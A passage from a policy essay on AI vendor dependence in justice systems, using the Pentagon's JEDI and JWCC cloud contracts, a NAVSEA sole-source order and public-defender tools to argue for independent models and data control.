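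Staff also need practice in doing the work by hand. Brian Walker, a public defender in Oregon, told Reynolds that JusticeText saved him up to ten hours a week. If he worked without it one week in ten, he would lose at most an hour a week on average. The office could also use the cases he reviewed by hand as held-back cases for testing the software. The main difficulty would be protecting that week from heavy caseloads, which many defenders always have.

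A dispute over a US Navy contract shows why this skill is worth keeping. G2 Ops, a small company, challenged an award to Amazon, and Amazon's lawyers asked about some of the cases G2 Ops had cited. G2 Ops's lawyers then admitted that the cases did not exist. GAO, which decided the challenge, thought the mistake looked like unchecked AI output (*G2 Ops, Inc*, 2026). The error came to light because Amazon's lawyers had a reason to look for it and went to the original source.

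### The Pentagon's move from one cloud company to four

The contract behind that dispute came out of the best-documented government attempt to avoid depending on one technology vendor. In 2017 the Pentagon conceived the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), under which a single company would run its cloud for up to ten years and $10 billion. Nextgov's *DOD's Long and Winding Road to (Hopefully) Deploying an Enterprise Cloud* recounts that Microsoft won the contract twice, but a court order in Amazon's lawsuit prevented most of the work. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021, citing changing needs and advances in the industry in a statement quoted by Janes.

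The replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, went to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022 and is worth up to $9 billion, according to Fortune (2022). The four companies are supposed to compete for each order unless only one of them can do the work. That exception was soon used. Perez, a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk, found that four initial orders were awarded without competition, two to Amazon and two to Microsoft. The contract database HigherGov lists a November 2024 Army order, worth up to $886.2 million, that had one bidder. Orders under the contract have exceeded $3 billion, according to MeriTalk, but there seems to be no public figure for how much of that was awarded competitively.

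In September 2025 the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which builds and maintains the Navy's ships, gave Microsoft an order to move one of its cloud systems to a new environment. NAVSEA's *Justification & Approval for Federal Acquisition Regulation Subpart 16.5 Acquisitions* explains why it did not hold a competition. The system used Microsoft's own services throughout for databases, encryption keys, monitoring and networking, and 15 Navy programmes depended on it. To use any other company, NAVSEA would have had to "re-engineer the solution from the ground up", get new security approvals and pay for two platforms during the change. NAVSEA had asked all four companies, including Microsoft, and the other three confirmed they could not support the whole system as it stood or in the time available.

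According to GAO's *G2 Ops, Inc* (2026), a separate decision on the Microsoft order, the command expected to pay Microsoft about $64.6 million over up to three years. It estimated that moving to another company would cost $80 million and take at least 36 months. Even if a rival had done all the work for free, switching would have cost the Navy about $15 million more than staying with Microsoft. The estimate may be too high, because it came from officials who were arguing against a competition. Four days earlier, they had made almost the same argument for another system, which they said only Amazon could move. That order was worth about $75.7 million, and they estimated the cost of leaving at $75 million.

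The command therefore had contracts with four vendors but only one practical choice for each system. An office that has contracts with several vendors can choose among them while a system is new, but it has less choice as it builds on services that only one vendor offers. A state that approved four AI companies for its justice offices could end up in the same position, and its prosecutor and defender could also pick the same company.

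Company B, whose product runs on A's model, depends on A much as G2 Ops depended on Microsoft. G2 Ops won the contract to run the Microsoft system in 2021, in a competition reserved for small businesses. The system ran on Microsoft's cloud, and by the time of the dispute G2 Ops's licence to resell that cloud had expired. According to G2 Ops, Microsoft refused repeated requests to renew it. GAO noted that G2 Ops could still get a licence from another reseller. A defender who buys from B could lose her product if A stopped supplying B, perhaps because A wanted her business for itself.

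NAVSEA plans to make its next systems easier to move by using open containers, which package a program with the software it needs to run. Bright and colleagues argue that such methods already work at scale. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Lessons from the Cloud(s)* (2026) generally praises the four-vendor contract but calls complete interoperability between clouds "next to impossible". A container can move a program to another cloud, but not its security approval or the staff's experience. The contract also gave little help at first, because an early Department of Defense statement of work excluded migration services.

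In November 2025, two months after these orders, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told contractors to keep at least two qualified sources for critical parts of a programme. In a justice system, such a rule would have to apply to each important task, because two vendors that each support a different office don't give either office a replacement.

### What one vendor does better

JEDI's designers had sensible reasons for wanting one company. A former senior defence official told Nextgov that programmers could have written software once and used it anywhere. Under the four-vendor contract, each programme has to choose a platform, and many lack the technical staff to choose well. According to PubK, the contracting officer also argued that joining parts from competing companies would create much greater security risks.

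A county with one vendor has one security review to read, one contract to manage and usually a better price. Evidence reaches the defender faster when everyone uses the same platform. If something goes wrong, the county knows which company to call, whereas in Shelby County the companies behind several linked systems could blame one another.

Some of these benefits don't require a single vendor, though. In June 2026 the Navy gave each of the four cloud companies a single order covering all Navy use of its services. ExecutiveBiz's *Navy's Neptune Awards Four JWCC Cloud Task Orders* reports that the Navy expects this to bring steeper volume discounts and faster purchases. A state could also pool its buyers and keep more than one supplier, buying one product for all its public defenders and another for all its prosecutors. It might lose part of the discount, but each group would still have far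 more bargaining power than one county office.

The police, prosecutor and defender need a common system to store and share evidence, but each could use a different company's AI to review it. This keeps most of the convenience of a single vendor and restores much of the independent check. It depends on the storage company letting rival tools read the files at a reasonable price, so the police contract has to require that from the start. An outage at the storage company would still stop work at all three offices.

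Having one company to hold responsible is less useful than it sounds, because that company can still blame something else. Tyler supplied both of the linked products in North Carolina and blamed many of the problems on human error. Buying from one company is not necessarily quicker either. The JEDI contract was to go to a single winner, which gave the losing companies a strong reason to sue. Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's former software chief, told Nextgov that waiting for JEDI probably delayed many programmes by two years.

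A county can reasonably choose one good vendor for scheduling, storage and routine letters. The case for paying more for an independent check is strongest where one office reviews another's work.

### Would defenders get the weaker model?

A rule that defenders must use a different vendor from prosecutors could hurt the people it is meant to protect. Prosecutors often have more money and buy earlier, so they might take the best product and leave defenders with a worse one. Cheong and colleagues found that cost and unsatisfactory tools already hold defenders back.

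A somewhat weaker tool can still strengthen the combined check if it makes different mistakes. Suppose again that the prosecutor's tool misses 10 in 100 errors, and that the correlations are the same as before. Fewer errors would get past both sides if the defender used another vendor's tool instead of the prosecutor's model, as long as that tool missed fewer than about 18 in 100.

But defenders also look for evidence that prosecutors have less reason to seek, such as a voice in the background that supports an alibi. If the defender's tool misses such evidence, it may go unnoticed, so a tool that misses 18 in 100 instead of 10 leaves her clients worse off. A tool that is good enough for checking police reports can therefore be too weak for building a defence.

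The better rule would give defenders a choice of models and the money to use them. A state could require any vendor that sells AI to prosecutors to offer defenders the same model on the same terms. The state could also pay for a second model from another company. A defender could then search for an alibi with the stronger model and check the police report with the other company's model. Running two models roughly doubles the cost of that part of the work. The defender also has two sets of results to read, so she might save the second model for serious charges and disputed evidence.

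### Building instead of buying

New Jersey's public defender worked with researchers at Princeton to build a search tool that finds relevant material in thousands of appeal briefs and hundreds of other internal documents (Stammbach and Henderson, 2026, *Why Public Defense Should Incorporate AI Carefully*). The tool runs on the state's own infrastructure. It avoids much of the risk of invented cases because it returns documents that lawyers already know and trust instead of writing new text.

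Stammbach and Henderson helped build the system, but they don't measure how much time it saves or what it cost to make. Jennifer Sellitti, one of the office's lawyers, says defenders now have more time with clients. The project had help from university researchers, which most public defenders could not easily get, and searching an office's own briefs is much simpler than analysing video from a dozen cameras. Still, the project shows that a public office can own a useful AI tool if the task is narrow. For offices that can't build one, Stammbach and Henderson suggest putting one person in charge of AI, and that person could also help the office negotiate with vendors.

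The International Criminal Court is trying to switch from Microsoft software it already uses to openDesk. The German government set up openDesk's maker, ZenDiS, in 2022, and the company also works with French authorities, according to TechSpot. Sharing development between governments spreads the cost. But the court gave no timetable when it confirmed the change, according to Particle.news' *International Criminal Court to Replace Microsoft Office With European Open-Source Suite OpenDesk*, so the cost of a full departure is not yet known from this case.

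Open-source software also needs paid support. In May 2026 the International Criminal Court asked for companies interested in supporting two versions of Linux and a database (*EOI 134930 SUSE, Ubuntu and Postgres Support Licences* (2026)). Several companies can usually support the same open-source program, unlike a proprietary one, so the court could change its support company and keep the software.

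The court appears to be planning to buy access to AI models. In August it announced that it would soon seek a gateway, a single system that passes requests to leading models (International Criminal Court's *EOI 135082 AI model access of frontier models via an AI Gateway* (2026)). A gateway makes it easier to change models after a cut-off or a bad update. But if the prosecutor, the judges and the defence all used it, its operator could become a new single point of failure, and the court would need to stop each office from seeing the others' requests.

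Training a leading model costs far more than a court or county can afford, so most public systems will probably combine bought or open-weight models with parts that the office controls. The most useful things to control are the data, the test cases and the choice of model. Owning a system's design is not enough to make changing vendors easy. The government owns NAVSEA's new cloud environment, Bluewater, but the command said that only Microsoft could move its existing system there without major redevelopment.

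Public ownership also leaves open who controls the system. If a state's justice ministry ran one model for police, prosecutors and defenders, no company could read their files or cut off their access, but the ministry might be able to. The offices would also share that model's mistakes. A public defender would need her own account and logs and the right to use a different model, just as with a private vendor.
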